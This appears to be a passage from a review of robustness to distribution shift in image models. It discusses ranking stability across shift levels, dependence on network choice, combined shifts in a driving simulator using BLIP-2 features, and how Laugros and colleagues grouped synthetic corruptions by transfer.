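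Rankings of training methods were more stable than these results suggest. The study gives accuracies at levels four to six for nine methods, using the models from each method that did best at level four. The rank correlation between accuracy at level four and at level six is 0.93 with a small network and about 0.80 with ResNet-50. Much of the fall in accuracy therefore happened because the task became harder for all the methods, and accuracy at level four was still a good guide to which methods would do well at level six.

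The choice of network mattered more. VREx, a method that tries to equalise the loss across training environments, ranked third of the nine methods at level four with the small network but last with ResNet-50. The rank correlation between the two networks across all nine methods is −0.52. Nine methods are too few to establish that the ranking reverses, but robustness gained in one network can't be assumed to carry over to another.

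Training on a severe shift protected networks against milder ones for noise, but not always for rotation. Both patterns appeared in a third dataset, which contained photographs made darker and noisier to imitate low light. Training on clean images and the fifth level of darkness protected against all milder levels, but using the tenth level instead made networks worse at mild levels and even on clean images.

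The study also trained a linear classifier to recognise clean digits using features from CLIP, which is known for its broad robustness. The classifier was as accurate on clean digits as a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and much more accurate on strongly rotated ones. But at the lightest noise level, it was more than 40 points less accurate than the ResNet-50. The study suggests that CLIP's training data contained very little of this noise, which would fit the view that robustness is a set of invariances learned from particular kinds of picture.

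### Several changes at once

Real conditions usually differ in several ways at once. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) varied five factors in a driving simulator: scene, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They trained most of their networks in one condition, a dry summer day on a rural road with cars.

Averaged across models, success fell by 31.2% when driving moved to a city, 31.0% at night, 10.3% when animals replaced cars, and 6.9% in rain. If the city and night shifts acted independently, each removing 31% of the remaining success, together they would lower success by about 52%. They lowered it by only 28.6%, less than either did alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting makes edges visible again at night.

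Performance fell far more under other combinations. It fell by 81.0% when the shift was from spring to summer and from day to night, and by 72.9% when the city changed too. But these figures seem to come from a small network trained on spring recordings, while the summer averages include much stronger models, so the comparison partly reflects which network the researchers tested.

The study's best evidence for general robustness came from networks that drove using features from a frozen foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data. With features from BLIP-2, a model that links images and text, average success was 89.0% after one change, 87.6% after two and 89.8% after three. A network of a similar type without such features fell from 100% in its training condition to 63.3%, 56.3% and 49.4%.

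However, the BLIP-2 averages hide a large specific weakness. The table gives success rates in individual conditions for two versions of BLIP-2, one trained only by day and the other by day and night. Both trained only on rural roads in dry summer weather, with cars.

| Test condition | Trained by day | Trained by day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, autumn | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| Rural, animals | 97.3% | 96.2% |
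| Rural, night, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% |
| City | 60.6% | 70.1% |
| City, night | 84.8% | 89.2% |
| City, rain | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| City, rain, animals | 84.8% | 81.0% |

When only one condition changed, the day-trained network kept a success rate of at least 92%, except in the city by day, where it fell to 60.6%. The average success rate stays level as changes accumulate because each average covers a different set of conditions. The average for one change covers five conditions, including the plain city scene, while the average for three changes covers only three, none of which is a dry city by day with cars or animals.

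After training at night, success in the city by day rose by 9.5 points, which suggests transfer between two quite different shifts. Success at night with animals fell by 5.4 points, even though night training should have made that condition more familiar. Each rate comes from 100 runs and can have a standard error of up to five points, so chance could explain both results, but not the gap between the city and the other single changes.

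These interactions are hard to explain with a simple list of invariances, such as one for night and one for cities. For a network, handling night in a city appears to require something different from handling night in the country. Similarly, when Jeon and colleagues combined shifts, adding a shortage or an unseen value to a spurious correlation hardly lowered accuracy any further.

### Groups of related shifts

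If named shifts are the wrong units, training results can supply better ones. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) grouped 40 artificial corruptions by how well training against one protects against another. They trained one network on each corruption and compared these networks with a standard one trained only on clean images.

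Let R₁(m) be the share of its clean accuracy that a network m keeps under corruption 1, and R₂(m) the share it keeps under corruption 2. If m₁ and m₂ are the networks trained on the two corruptions and s is the standard network, the overlap between the corruptions is

½ × [ (R₂(m₁) − R₂(s)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(s)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(s)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(s)) ],

or zero if this is negative. For example, suppose that under blur the standard network keeps 40% of its accuracy, a network trained on blur keeps 80%, and a network trained on noise keeps 60%. Training on noise then brings half the benefit of training on blur. The overlap is the average of this fraction and the one for the opposite direction.

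Laugros and colleagues sorted the corruptions into six groups by the similarity of their patterns of overlap. Five are changes of position or shape, blurs, changes of lighting, fine-grained damage such as noise, and changes of colour. The sixth is a mixture. They then tested the groups on 21 other models, most of them trained with some robustness method. The mean correlation between accuracy losses was 0.67 for corruptions in the same group and 0.10 for those in different groups.

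These two numbers give a rough estimate of how much of robustness is general. Suppose that every score is the sum of three independent parts, which are a general factor, a factor for its group and a part specific to that corruption, and that each kind of factor has the same weight in every score. Scores from different groups share only the general factor, so it accounts for 10% of the variance. Scores from the same group also share the group factor, which accounts for another 57%. The remaining 33% is specific to one corruption. Under these assumptions, the group factor explains far more of the variance than the general factor does.

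The groups also help to predict robustness to natural shifts. Laugros and colleagues drew many sets of six corruptions and correlated average accuracy losses on each set with losses on five natural test sets, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. The mean correlation was 0.67 when the six corruptions came from two groups, 0.69 when they came from three and 0.72 when they came from all six. This would be expected if a natural shift changes several properties of an image at once. The differences are small, though, and the correlations probably overstate shared robustness, because Laugros and colleagues used plain losses of accuracy. ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.86 in their sample, but Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 using effective robustness.

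Robustness that transfers within a few groups of shifts fits these experiments better than one general trait or a separate invariance for every shift. This grouping explains why AugMix and DeepAugment protect against many changes in fine detail and texture, including real blur, but not against a shift to French storefronts. The choice of six groups is partly arbitrary, since Laugros and colleagues stopped adding groups once the average similarity within them passed a chosen threshold, and a different list of corruptions would have given different groups. Corruptions that look similar also don't always belong to the same group. For example, robustness does not transfer between uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise.
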